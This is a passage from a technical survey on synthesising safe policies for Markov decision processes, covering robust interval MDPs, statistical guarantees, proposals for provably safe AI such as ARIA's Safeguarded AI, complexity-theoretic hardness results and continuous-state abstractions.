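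x(s) = maximum over actions a of [ minimum over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · x(s′) ].

The agent chooses a policy that minimises the worst-case crash probability over all models in the set. This worst case is an upper bound on the policy's crash probability under each of them, so it holds for the real system if the set contains the true probabilities.

In an interval MDP, each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound. The worst-case probabilities are then easy to compute. Each possible next state first gets its lower bound. The remaining probability then goes to these states in order from worst to best for the agent, raising each as far as its upper bound until none is left.

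Suppose that an engineer knows the transitions from Wide only to this extent:

| Next state | Lower bound | Upper bound | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Wide | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Goal | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.89, which leaves 0.11 to assign. In the worst case, 0.03 of this goes to Crash, which reaches its upper bound, and the remaining 0.08 goes to Wide, so Goal stays at its lower bound. The crash probability is then 0.04/0.49, or about 0.082, the smallest limit the engineer can guarantee for the long route. With the most favorable probabilities in the same intervals, the crash probability would be only 0.018.

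Suilen and colleagues define interval MDPs so that the probability of every possible transition has a lower bound above zero, and every other transition has probability exactly zero. This keeps the graph of possible transitions fixed, which the standard algorithms require. The intervals therefore protect against wrong probabilities but not against missing transitions. For example, if the model omits a possible crash from some state, the worst case computed from the model will not include that crash.

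### Why the sets must be independent

The robust equation assumes that the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action. This assumption, called rectangularity, makes the problem tractable because each minimum involves only one small set. Without it, the choice in one state could restrict the choices in others, and the algorithm would have to consider them all together.

Suilen and colleagues give the complexity of evaluating a fixed policy with discounted rewards when nature must choose one model for the whole run. Evaluation takes polynomial time if the sets are independent and convex (any mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted). It is NP-hard if the sets may depend on one another across states, which means a fast algorithm for it would also solve many problems that have no known fast algorithm. In the intermediate case, the distributions for different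 actions in the same state may depend on each other, but different states remain independent. Evaluation still takes polynomial time, but the best policy may have to randomise.

Independence also means that the optimal worst-case reward is the same whether the probabilities in a state stay fixed or may change on every visit. Such a guarantee therefore covers a road whose grip varies from hour to hour, as long as the probabilities stay within their sets.

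Finding the best robust policy is harder than evaluating one. The natural extension of the linear program for MDPs is not convex. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, avoided this problem by writing a series of policy-iteration steps into one larger linear program, whose solution gives the exact worst-case value. They also proved that, for interval MDPs with a fixed discount factor, the number of arithmetic operations in robust policy iteration is polynomial in the size of the model, however many digits the probabilities have. These bounds do not directly apply to a limit on the probability of ever crashing, which involves no discount. Extending them would be difficult, because a comparable linear program that let the discount factor vary with the problem would also give a polynomial algorithm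 for parity games, and whether such an algorithm exists is a long-standing open question.

Treating linked probabilities as independent makes the guarantee too cautious. Suppose a drone flies two legs in a side wind that makes one leg more dangerous and the other safer. The crash probabilities are 0.05 + w and 0.05 − w, where w is unknown but lies between −0.04 and 0.04. The probability of a crash over both legs is then at most about 0.099. An interval MDP gives each leg the interval from 0.01 to 0.09 and ignores the link between them, so its worst case uses 0.09 for both legs and gives 0.172. This is still a valid upper bound, because the intervals include every pair of probabilities that can occur. But an engineer who relied on it to enforce a limit of 0.1 would reject a policy that meets the limit.

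Worst-case planning is also cautious because it gives a freak storm the same weight as an ordinary day. If there are weather records, one can instead ask for a policy that is safe in at least 99% of conditions, and use a sample of past days to obtain a statistical guarantee for a new day. Suilen and colleagues stress that it matters whether the drone can observe the weather before take-off. If it can, it can use a different policy for each kind of weather. Otherwise a single policy has to handle every kind, which is usually harder.

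### Intervals from data

Intervals usually come from counting. Suppose that someone observes n moves from Wide, and a fraction f of them end in Crash. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, states that the true probability differs from f by more than

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

with probability at most δ. The model has several unknown probabilities, and all of the intervals have to be right at once. It is enough to divide the permitted chance of error among them. In the example there are five uncertain transitions, two from Narrow and three from Wide, so an overall error of 0.01 allows 0.002 for each.

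Assume that the observed fractions happen to equal the original values of 0.02, 0.48 and 0.5. The guarantee for the long route then depends on the amount of data:

| Observed moves from Wide | Margin on each probability | Guaranteed limit on crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0588 | 0.151 |
| 10,000 | 0.0186 | 0.074 |
| 100,000 | 0.0059 | 0.0498 |

The true crash probability is 0.0385 in all three rows, yet it takes about 100,000 observations to prove that it is below 0.05. Halving the margin takes four times as much data. Hoeffding's margin is the same for rare and common events, and other inequalities give a smaller margin when crashes are rare. The Weissman bound instead limits the total error of a whole distribution, so at most a fixed amount of probability can shift to the worst next state.

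The last row supports the claim, with at least 99% confidence, that the policy crashes with probability at most 0.0498. The 99% refers to the data collection, which has at most a 1% chance of producing an unlucky sample whose intervals miss a true value. In that case, the limit of 0.0498 might be wrong. Researchers call this a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. It covers only sampling error, so the 99% does not apply if someone collected the data in summer and the vehicle drives in winter.

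PAC-MDP, a stricter standard in learning theory, also requires the amount of data to grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Suilen and colleagues explain that no objective with an unlimited horizon can meet it. The slow version of Wide helps show why, since its outcome depends on differences of 10⁻⁷ and even a model with very few states can contain far smaller ones. For such objectives, statistical methods can only report the best bounds that the data support so far.

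### Guarantees for general AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending guarantees of this form to advanced AI. Their approach has three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Synthesis for an MDP has the same structure on a small scale. People disagree about whether anyone can write down the world model and the specification for the dangers that matter most.

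Dickson does not think proofs can guarantee safety in the physical world, at least in the near term. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whose connection with the physical world is always an estimate. Self-driving cars, despite enormous investment, come with no proof that they will not crash. Some of the proposal's supporters hope to prove that a DNA synthesis machine poses little risk of harm. Dickson replies that predicting the effect of a new virus would require simulating a human body for years, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing, and mapping just a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he compares the biology required to a thousand years of progress. He supports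 using AI to write verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

In a reply published with Dickson's essay, a reader objects that Dickson chose an unnecessarily hard version of the task. The proposal included synthesisers that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. This claim is more modest and much more plausible, because a machine can compare a sequence with a list without simulating people. But such a synthesiser protects only against the listed pathogens, so the difficulty moves from the world model to the specification.

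Steve Omohundro, who with the physicist Max Tegmark had argued for provably safe systems, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones that are provably safe. This is a good answer to general impossibility results, such as the undecidability of the halting problem. It also weakens Young's argument. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete, but such a result concerns the hardest cases, which a designer may be able to avoid.

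Another commenter pointed out that a programmer can prove that a program behaves as intended, or that attackers cannot make it do otherwise, but that proving it will never harm other systems is much harder, even if it is well designed. A series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody's database server, and to rule this out the specification would have to describe every way in which every other system can fail. Omohundro then explained that he aimed to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI, which is a narrower and more realistic goal.

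Dalrymple launched the largest public test of these ideas, Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It was originally meant to show that AI could work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions. Some of the funded work used MDP methods directly. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes a project that applies the model checker PRISM to AI systems that manage business processes.

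The plan has since changed substantially. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped the machine-learning part because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for it went to tools for modelling and verification. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although existing projects will finish as scheduled. Dalrymple became an adviser and Nora Ammann took over as director. In her May 2026 plan, Ammann concedes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, now focuses first on cybersecurity.

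Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because a program's code is much closer to a complete model than any description of a power grid or a human body. There is also a precedent in HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, where formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Ammann expects AI agents to take over much of the work of finding proofs. People would then focus on the specifications and assumptions, which they would still have to check themselves.

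## Why the number of states explodes and what complexity theory proves

The algorithms for safety games, crash probabilities and rewards all work through a list of states, and this list grows quickly with the size of the system. Suppose k drones share a 10-by-10 grid. One drone has 100 possible positions, so k drones have 100^k joint positions. Value iteration stores one number per state. At 8 bytes per number, five drones need 80 gigabytes, which a large server can hold. Ten drones need 8 × 10²⁰ bytes, or 800 million terabytes. Further details multiply the number of states, so adding a ten-level battery gauge to each of the five drones raises it from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵.

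Researchers call this exponential growth state-space explosion. An algorithm might avoid it by computing a safe policy directly from a short description of the drones, without listing the states. Complexity theory shows how far this is possible, which depends on how the modeller writes the model down.

### Explicit and factored descriptions

An explicit description lists every state and transition, as the seven-row table does. A factored description lists variables and the rules by which each action changes them. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) compares the two for an agent that can toss any one of ten coins. The factored description needs about one line per coin. The explicit description has 2¹⁰ states and gives a probability for every pair of states under each of the ten actions, for a total of more than ten million numbers.

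Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input, so the same computation can count as fast for one description of a problem and slow for a shorter one. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of the input length n. EXPTIME allows a running time of 2 to the power of any polynomial in n. PSPACE, which limits memory rather than time to a polynomial in n, contains P and lies within EXPTIME. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be quickly translated into it, so that a fast algorithm for it would solve them all quickly. It is complete if it also belongs to the class.

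Solving an explicit MDP is a problem in P. Linear programming solves it in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the number of digits in the probabilities and costs, as *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013) explains. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that the problem is also P-complete. Using many processors in parallel is therefore unlikely to speed it up dramatically, because the same speed-up would then be available for every problem in P. The same paper gives very fast parallel algorithms for deterministic MDPs, in which actions have no random effects.

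*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) describes a construction that shows why deciding whether a safe policy exists is P-hard. It turns each gate in a logic circuit of AND and OR gates into a state. The agent starts at the output and moves back towards the inputs. At an OR gate it chooses which way to go, and at an AND gate a fair coin flip determines the direction. The circuit outputs 1 exactly if the agent has a policy that never ends at an input of 0. Deciding whether absolute safety is achievable is therefore P-complete, even though absolute safety is the easiest requirement.

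### How a factored MDP encodes a long computation

An algorithm that receives a factored description can always write out all the states and run the usual algorithm on them, but this takes exponential time. No algorithm can avoid exponential time in the worst case, because the problem is EXPTIME-complete, even for absolute safety.

To prove hardness, take any computation that runs for fewer than T = 2^m steps, where m is polynomial in the length of the input. Write the computation as a grid with one row per time step and one column per memory cell. The rules of the machine then determine each entry from three neighbouring entries in the row above. The grid is far too large to store in a state, but a game can check it one entry at a time:

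1. The state records a row number, a column number and the symbol that the agent claims is there. This takes only about 2m bits.
2. The game starts in the last row with the claim that the machine accepts its input.
3. On each move, the agent names three symbols for the entries above that would produce the claimed one. A random transition selects one of these three claims as the next state.
4. In the top row, the MDP compares the claim with the machine's actual input and moves to Crash if the claim is false.

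If the machine accepts, an agent that always names the true symbols never crashes. If the machine does not accept, the opening claim is false, and every false claim depends on at least one false claim above it. Some sequence of random selections therefore leads from one false claim to the next until the agent crashes. So a policy that never crashes exists if and only if the machine accepts. A fast algorithm for factored safety games would therefore speed up every computation in EXPTIME. Lusena and colleagues use a similar construction, with the gates of an exponentially large circuit in place of the grid.

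Rintanen's *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* proves the same hardness using a game that Michael Littman had already used for finite horizons. Two players take turns flipping the truth values of their own variables, and the first to make a given formula true wins. The policy plays one side, and random moves replace the opponent's. Each step earns a reward of 1 until the opponent wins, and 0 afterwards. Only a policy that never loses can therefore average a reward of 1, so this is also a safety question.

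Rintanen also considers MDPs with a single action, where there is nothing to decide. Evaluating them is still PSPACE-hard, because the variables can represent a computer's memory and the action can carry out the computer's next step.

### Deadlines that take few digits to write

Even an explicit description can be short compared with the work it requires. A deadline of a billion moves takes only 30 binary digits to write, but value iteration needs a billion rounds to reach it. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can avoid this growth in general. Deciding whether a given first action is optimal is EXPTIME-complete when the deadline is written in binary. This settled a question that had been open since Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's paper. The result also holds when the objective is simply to reach a target within the deadline.

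In the example with Start and Goal, the best action changes only once as the number of moves left grows. In other MDPs, it can keep changing in patterns as complicated as the steps of a computer program. The proof uses programs that repeatedly apply rules such as x ← max(x + y, y + y). This rule becomes a state x with two actions. One leads to x or y with probability 1/2 each, and the other always leads to y. Starting from x, the highest probability of being at the target after i moves equals the program's value for x after i rounds, divided by 2^i. Value iteration on the MDP therefore runs the program, and such programs can simulate any computation in EXPTIME.

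The problem is in P, however, if the horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the model. So is deciding whether some policy reaches the target within H moves with probability 1, even if H is written in binary. The theorem concerns the exactly optimal action, even if it is only slightly better than the next best, so it does not show that a nearly optimal policy is hard to find. Balaji and colleagues left open how hard it is to decide whether any policy achieves a given expected reward.

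### Approximate answers

Engineers can usually accept an approximate answer, and the grid construction alone does not prove that finding one is hard. If the machine rejects, a cleverly lying agent may crash with a probability as low as 3^(−T), which is less than 10^(−470) for a grid of about a thousand rows. The construction therefore proves that telling a crash probability of zero from a positive one is hard, but not that telling zero from 0.01 is hard.

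Lusena and colleagues proved that it is EXPTIME-hard to approximate the best expected reward of a factored MDP to within any fixed amount. Their proof uses enormous rewards to offset the tiny probabilities, and these rewards have too many digits to write down in polynomial space. The proof does not apply to crash probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. They note that results differ for criteria with fixed bounds, such as the probability of reaching a goal.

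Probabilities are also hard to approximate. Allender, Arora and colleagues show this for runs of polynomial length in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, using interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that the answer to a problem is yes. The verifier has little time but can toss coins. Every PSPACE problem has an interactive proof in which the prover can succeed if the answer is yes, but almost certainly fails if it is no. In the corresponding factored MDP, the variables hold the verifier's memory and the agent chooses the prover's messages. The highest expected reward equals the highest probability with which the agent can make the verifier accept. An algorithm that could estimate this probability to within 0.1 could solve every problem in PSPACE.

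For runs of unlimited length, adding restarts to the grid game gives a stronger result. Each time the agent survives to the top row, the MDP tosses a fair coin up to 4T times. If every toss comes up heads, the agent reaches Goal. At the first tails, the game restarts from the opening claim. The MDP needs only a few extra bits to count the tosses. If the machine accepts, a truthful agent reaches Goal with probability 1. If it does not, each round ends in Crash with probability at least 3^(−T) and in Goal with probability at most 16^(−T), so the overall chance of reaching Goal is at most (3/16)^T. Even an algorithm that only distinguishes success probabilities near 1 from those near 0 could therefore decide any problem in EXPTIME. The runs in this argument are extremely long, however, so the PSPACE result is the relevant one for a mission with a realistic deadline.

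### Policies too large to write down

Even if someone could compute the best policy, it might be too large to store. A table with one action per state is exponentially longer than the MDP's factored description. Some policies are much shorter to write down, such as "always take the same action", but that doesn't guarantee that every factored MDP has a good policy that fits in a small program or neural network.

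Allender and colleagues showed that this hope is probably false. They constructed a family of factored MDPs for which no logic circuit of polynomial size computes a policy whose expected reward is within a polynomial factor of the best. Such circuits can represent all the standard kinds of function in AI and statistics. In their construction, a small circuit for the policy could act as the prover in an interactive proof, and combining it with the verifier would give a small circuit that solves a PSPACE problem. The result therefore assumes that some PSPACE problems have no polynomial-size circuits, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. Liberatore reached a similar conclusion for optimal policies from another widely held assumption.

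In these MDPs the policy itself is long, which is a separate difficulty from computing it. For comparison, colouring a map-like network with three colours so that no neighbours match can be hard, but a finished colouring is always short. Liberatore also proved that deciding whether a good policy of limited size exists is easier than deciding whether any good policy exists, but the best small policy may be much worse than the best one overall.

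### Long temporal-logic formulas

The running time also depends on the requirement, which is part of the input. In 1995 Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis proved that synthesizing a policy for an MDP from a linear temporal logic formula is complete for doubly exponential time, in which the exponent grows exponentially with the length of the formula. For a fixed formula, the time is only polynomial in the size of the explicit model.

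The automaton that tracks the formula causes this growth. Suppose the system displays a series of n-bit codes, and the final code must match an earlier one. A formula whose length is polynomial in n can express this requirement by comparing the codes bit by bit. A deterministic automaton, however, has to remember which codes have appeared. There are 2^n codes, so it needs a different state for each of the 2^(2^n) possible sets of them. Five-bit codes require more than four billion states, and six-bit codes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Many practical requirements are far simpler, such as the braking rule, whose automaton has three states.

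### Agents that see only part of the state

An agent with incomplete information must choose the same action in situations it cannot tell apart, which makes even explicit models hard to solve. The standard illustration uses 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause offers three options, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". 3-SAT is complete for NP, the class of problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time.

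In the construction of Lusena and colleagues, the MDP goes through the clauses of a Boolean formula, and the agent chooses a value for each variable in them. The agent sees only the variable's name, not the clause. A memoryless policy therefore chooses the same value each time a variable comes up, and it reaches the goal if and only if these values satisfy every clause. Finding the best memoryless policy is thus NP-hard. So is finding one guaranteed to come within a constant factor of the best, or even one at least as good as the average policy.

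When the agent has memory and the horizon is short, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis add that an optimal policy probably cannot be run efficiently, even after unlimited computation in advance. If the agent observes nothing, it can only fix a sequence of actions in advance, and the problem becomes NP-complete. Over an unlimited horizon, the problem is undecidable whether the agent receives partial observations or none. Lusena and colleagues cite an easier case, in which only a bounded number of states share each observation and the probability of reaching a goal can be approximated in polynomial time.

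Planning for two cooperating agents is harder than planning for one. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is hard for NEXPTIME, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, when each agent has its own observations, even if the two sets of observations together reveal the full state. In their proof, each agent privately receives a location on an exponentially large floor and must choose a tile for it. The MDP checks the answers for neighbouring locations. The agents can be sure of passing only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole floor, which may be extremely hard to find.

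### Which results rest on unproved assumptions

The following table brings these problems together. "Short" means that the horizon is at most polynomial in the length of the input.

| Description | Information and horizon | Complexity | Is a polynomial-time algorithm ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Full, short or infinite | P-complete | No, several exist |
| Explicit | Full, long horizon in binary, exactly optimal first action | EXPTIME-complete | Yes |
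| Explicit, with a temporal-logic formula | Full, infinite | Complete for doubly exponential time | Yes |
| Factored | Full, short | PSPACE-hard | If P ≠ PSPACE |
| Factored | Full, infinite | EXPTIME-complete | Yes |
| Explicit | None, short | NP-complete | If P ≠ NP |
| Explicit | Partial, short | PSPACE-complete | If P ≠ PSPACE |
| Explicit, two agents | Separate observations, short | NEXPTIME-complete | Yes |
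| Explicit | Partial, infinite | Undecidable | Yes, no algorithm exists at all |

The results for EXPTIME need no assumption because the time hierarchy theorem proves that P and EXPTIME are different. The proof uses the question of whether a given program, run on its own text of length n, answers yes within 2^n steps. Simulating the program settles this in exponential time. If a polynomial-time program could settle it too, a second program could run the first one and give the opposite answer. If the second program's text is long enough for it to finish within 2^n steps, it would answer yes about itself exactly when the correct answer is no. This contradiction shows that no polynomial-time program can settle the question. Any EXPTIME-hard problem is at least as hard as this one.

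The theorem applies to deterministic algorithms on ordinary computers, including parallel ones with polynomially many processors. Nobody has proved that randomised algorithms, which may err with small probability, cannot solve EXPTIME-complete problems in polynomial time, though hardly any researchers expect that they can. EXPTIME-hardness also does not guarantee that running time grows as fast as 2^n, because the translation may lengthen the input. The guaranteed growth may be only 2^√n, or 2 to the power of some smaller root of n.

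This distinction became important in October 2026, when AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. The hypothesis states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), Anthropic's method takes time 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)), whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. The same paper finds that no algorithm of this type improves on older ones for general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Impagliazzo told The Standard (*Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026) that he expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field.

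Hundreds of published lower bounds relied on the hypothesis. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose basing them on a weaker one, which rules out only running times of 2^(n^(1−ε)) for constant ε > 0. The EXPTIME results for MDPs never used either hypothesis, so the new algorithms don't affect them. The NP-hardness results also stand, since 3-SAT still has no known polynomial-time algorithm. But a claim that one of these NP-hard problems needs time 2^(cn) can no longer be based on 3-SAT needing that much time.

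Whether P equals NP is still open. In November 2026 the two companies also separated VP from VNP, but Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains that this does not settle the question, because VP and VNP concern computing algebraic expressions rather than answering yes-or-no questions. Even a proof that P equals NP would not make factored MDPs solvable in polynomial time.

### An exponential lower bound for policy iteration

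Hardness for a complexity class limits every possible algorithm, but some lower bounds apply only to one algorithm. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, September 2026) proves such a bound for the standard form of policy iteration, which switches to the best action in every state at once. The number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of states, even if no action has a random effect and no state has more than two actions. Earlier exponential examples needed random transitions and a number of actions per state that grew with the model, and researchers had long asked whether deterministic MDPs were easier for this method.

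The proof makes policy iteration count in binary. Groups of states represent the bits of a number, and each bit is 0 or 1 depending on the action that the current policy takes there. The rewards make policy iteration pass through policies that represent 0, 1, 2 and so on, in order. A 30-bit counter needs 3,549 states and forces more than a billion rounds. The example needs a discount factor extremely close to 1. It also uses very large rewards, but the number of rounds can still grow faster than any polynomial when all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 88.

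Despite this lower bound, linear programming solves deterministic MDPs in polynomial time. So does Dantzig's rule, a variant of policy iteration that switches only the action with the largest improvement before evaluating the policy again. Changing one state at a time does not guarantee polynomial time, however. Littman and colleagues describe an example in which always updating the lowest-numbered state that can be improved takes exponentially many steps. Standard policy iteration also remains polynomial for any fixed discount factor. The lower bound concerns discounted and average rewards, so it does not directly cover the probability of a crash. In practice, standard policy iteration is often fast, as it was on Storm's board-game model.

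### What "intractable" does and does not mean

In complexity theory, a problem is intractable if no polynomial-time algorithm solves all its instances, but particular instances may still be easy. For example, if five drones fly in separate areas and never affect one another, an algorithm can solve five small problems with at most 100 states each instead of one with 10¹⁰ states. Many real systems have some structure of this kind that an algorithm can exploit. Lusena and colleagues also stress that existing algorithms are fast and accurate on many instances, although nobody can guarantee this for all of them.

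The travelling salesman problem shows the gap between finding a good answer and proving how good it is. Its decision version, which asks whether a round trip through given places exists within a given distance, is NP-complete. Eurasia Review recounts how Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003, with a length of 855,597 units. By June, researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his was within a hundredth of one per cent of the best. Proving that no shorter tour exists took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years on a single processor. Similarly, a policy may be excellent long before anyone can prove a useful bound on its crash probability.

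Conversely, a polynomial-time algorithm can be too slow to use in practice. Littman and colleagues noted that people rarely used the linear-programming methods with polynomial guarantees because they ran so slowly. Each round of policy iteration has to solve a system of N linear equations, one for each state, which takes about N³ steps by ordinary elimination. For five drones this is 10³⁰ steps, so a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need more than 30,000 years per round.

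Value iteration needs much less work per round. Suppose each drone can hover or move in one of four directions, and a gust may cancel any move. The five drones then have 3,125 joint actions with up to 32 possible results each, so one round takes about 10¹⁵ multiplications, which is feasible on a supercomputer. But each additional drone multiplies the states by 100, the actions by 5 and the possible results by 2, so the computer would have to be a thousand times faster to finish a round in the same time.

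## Continuous state spaces and the exponential cost of precision

The drones on the 10-by-10 grid had only 100 positions each. A real drone's position, speed and battery charge vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states, and value iteration can't store a number for each one. The usual remedy is to divide the state space into finitely many cells and compute with those. This can give a valid guarantee, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality.

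### From a continuous system to a finite model

In a continuous state space, each state x and action a has a probability density p(y | x, a) over next states y instead of a list of probabilities. A finite abstraction is a finite model that stands in for the continuous one, with a bound on the error this introduces. As an example, take a robot in a corridor two metres wide. Its state is its distance from the centre line, between −1 and 1, and each step adds a random disturbance of up to half a metre either way, with all values equally likely. The construction has five steps:

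1. Divide a bounded region into cells, so that each cell lies wholly inside or wholly outside the unsafe area. Everything beyond the region becomes one extra unsafe state. The corridor could have ten cells, each 0.2 metres wide.
2. Choose a finite list of actions, such as a few steering angles.
3. For each cell, action and target cell, find the lowest and highest probability of landing in the target, over all starting points in the cell.
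4. Treat these numbers as the intervals of an interval MDP and solve it by robust value iteration.
5. Carry the policy back. At each step, the robot looks up the cell it is in and takes the action chosen for that cell.

Suppose the robot steers straight ahead from the cell between 0 and 0.2, and the target is the cell between 0.4 and 0.6. From 0, the robot can drift no further than 0.5, so it lands in the target with probability 0.1. From anywhere between 0.1 and 0.2, the whole target is within reach and the probability is 0.2. The interval is therefore [0.1, 0.2]. Similarly, the probability of hitting the wall from the last cell lies between 0.3 and 0.5.

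*Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2024) proves that the real system then satisfies the requirement with a probability between the lower and upper bounds computed for the starting cell. This holds because, wherever the robot is within a cell, its true distribution is among those that the interval MDP allows. The short list of actions doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the policy uses only those actions. However, a policy that uses other actions may be better.

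### How many cells a given precision needs

An older construction picks one representative point in each cell and uses that point's transition probabilities for the whole cell. The result is an ordinary MDP, and a separate calculation bounds the error. Alessandro Abate, Sadegh Soudjani and colleagues developed the standard bound.

Let A be the safe region and let V_k(x) be the largest probability of staying in A for k more steps from x. Then V_0(x) = 1 everywhere in A, and

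V_{k+1}(x) = maximum over actions a of ∫ p(y | x, a) · V_k(y) dy, with y ranging over A.

Assume that the density changes gradually as the starting point moves. Formally, p(y | x, a) and p(y | x′, a) differ by at most H times the distance between x and x′, where H is the Lipschitz constant. Distance here means the largest difference in any one variable. Let w be the width of a cell and L the volume of A.

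Replacing x by the representative point of its cell changes the density by at most Hw at every y. Since V_k never exceeds 1, the integral changes by at most HLw. The next step inherits this error but doesn't enlarge it, because taking a weighted average or a maximum never increases the largest error. Each step therefore adds at most HLw, and after K steps the error is at most

K · H · L · w.

*IMPaCT* (Wooding and Lavaei, 2024) gives this bound for finite MDPs. The bound also applies to the policy the robot runs, so that policy's true safety probability is at least the computed probability minus KHLw.

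Suppose each variable ranges from 0 to 1, so L = 1, and an engineer wants to compute the safety probability over ten steps to within 0.1. If H = 1, the cells must be 0.01 wide. Two variables then need ten thousand cells (100²), and six variables need a trillion (100⁶).

A Lipschitz constant of 1 is optimistic, however. If each variable receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, H is about 137 for two variables and about 60,000 for six, because the density's peak is taller and steeper in higher dimensions. A sharper calculation partly avoids this problem by considering only the total probability that shifts when the starting point moves across a cell. This total is at most about 4w for each variable.

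| Model and error bound | Cells for two variables | Cells for six variables |
|---|---|---|
| H = 1, standard bound | 10⁴ | 10¹² |
| Gaussian noise, standard bound | 1.9 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Gaussian noise, sharper calculation | 6.4 × 10⁵ | 2 × 10²⁰ |

Much of the cell count in the middle row comes from a crude estimate, but even the sharper calculation needs far too many cells for six variables. In every row, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of cells by 4 for two variables and by 64 for six. Each pair of cells may need its own transition probability, and the number of pairs grows by factors of 16 and 4,096.

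The standard bound also grows with the number of steps K, so it gives no guarantee for a system that runs forever. Wooding and Lavaei use interval MDPs for such systems, because the intervals account for the differences within a cell. But they report that infinite-horizon safety problems often produce a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, or two bounds of 0. Two bounds of 0 may be correct, because Gaussian noise has no maximum size and will eventually push many systems out of any bounded region.

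### When a finer grid does not help

*On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) points out that dividing the grid into smaller cells sometimes leaves the bounds unchanged or even makes them worse. This happens because an interval MDP bounds the probability of each target cell separately.

Suppose the disturbance falls into ten equally likely bands. Each band moves the robot into one of two neighbouring cells, depending on where it started within its present cell. Band 1 leads to cell 1 or 2, band 2 to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to cell 11, which is next to the wall. Each middle cell can receive any probability from 0 to 0.2, and each end cell from 0 to 0.1. In the interval MDP, nature may therefore put 0.1 in cell 6, 0.2 in each of cells 7 to 10 and 0.1 in cell 11. The robot then always lands in the dangerous half of the range, which is impossible from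 any real starting point. The same can happen with a hundred bands and cells a tenth as wide.

In this example, a set-valued MDP gives each band a fixed probability of 0.1 and lets nature choose only between that band's two cells. Nature can then shift the robot by at most one cell, and this shift approaches zero as the cells shrink. In *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025), Gracia and Lahijanian proved that, for the same partition, set-valued MDPs give tighter guarantees than interval MDPs. Set-valued MDPs do not require linear programming.

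The 2026 paper adds that, for finite horizons and suitably smooth systems, the bounds from set-valued MDPs converge to the true probability as the grid becomes finer. Repeated refinement therefore produces a policy within any chosen distance of the best one in finite time, though the final grid may still be large. Interval MDPs built from the sets of reachable states have no such guarantee, although they converge in simpler cases where the exact range of each transition probability is available.

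### What current tools can solve

The benchmark times below illustrate this in practice, but they are only roughly comparable because they come from different machines. Wooding and Lavaei tested their tool, IMPaCT, on a machine with 128 processor cores and 2 terabytes of memory. Mathiesen and colleagues used 12 cores and 200 gigabytes. A third set of results, from a friendly competition between tools reported by Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2025) in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, comes from a desktop computer with 16 gigabytes.

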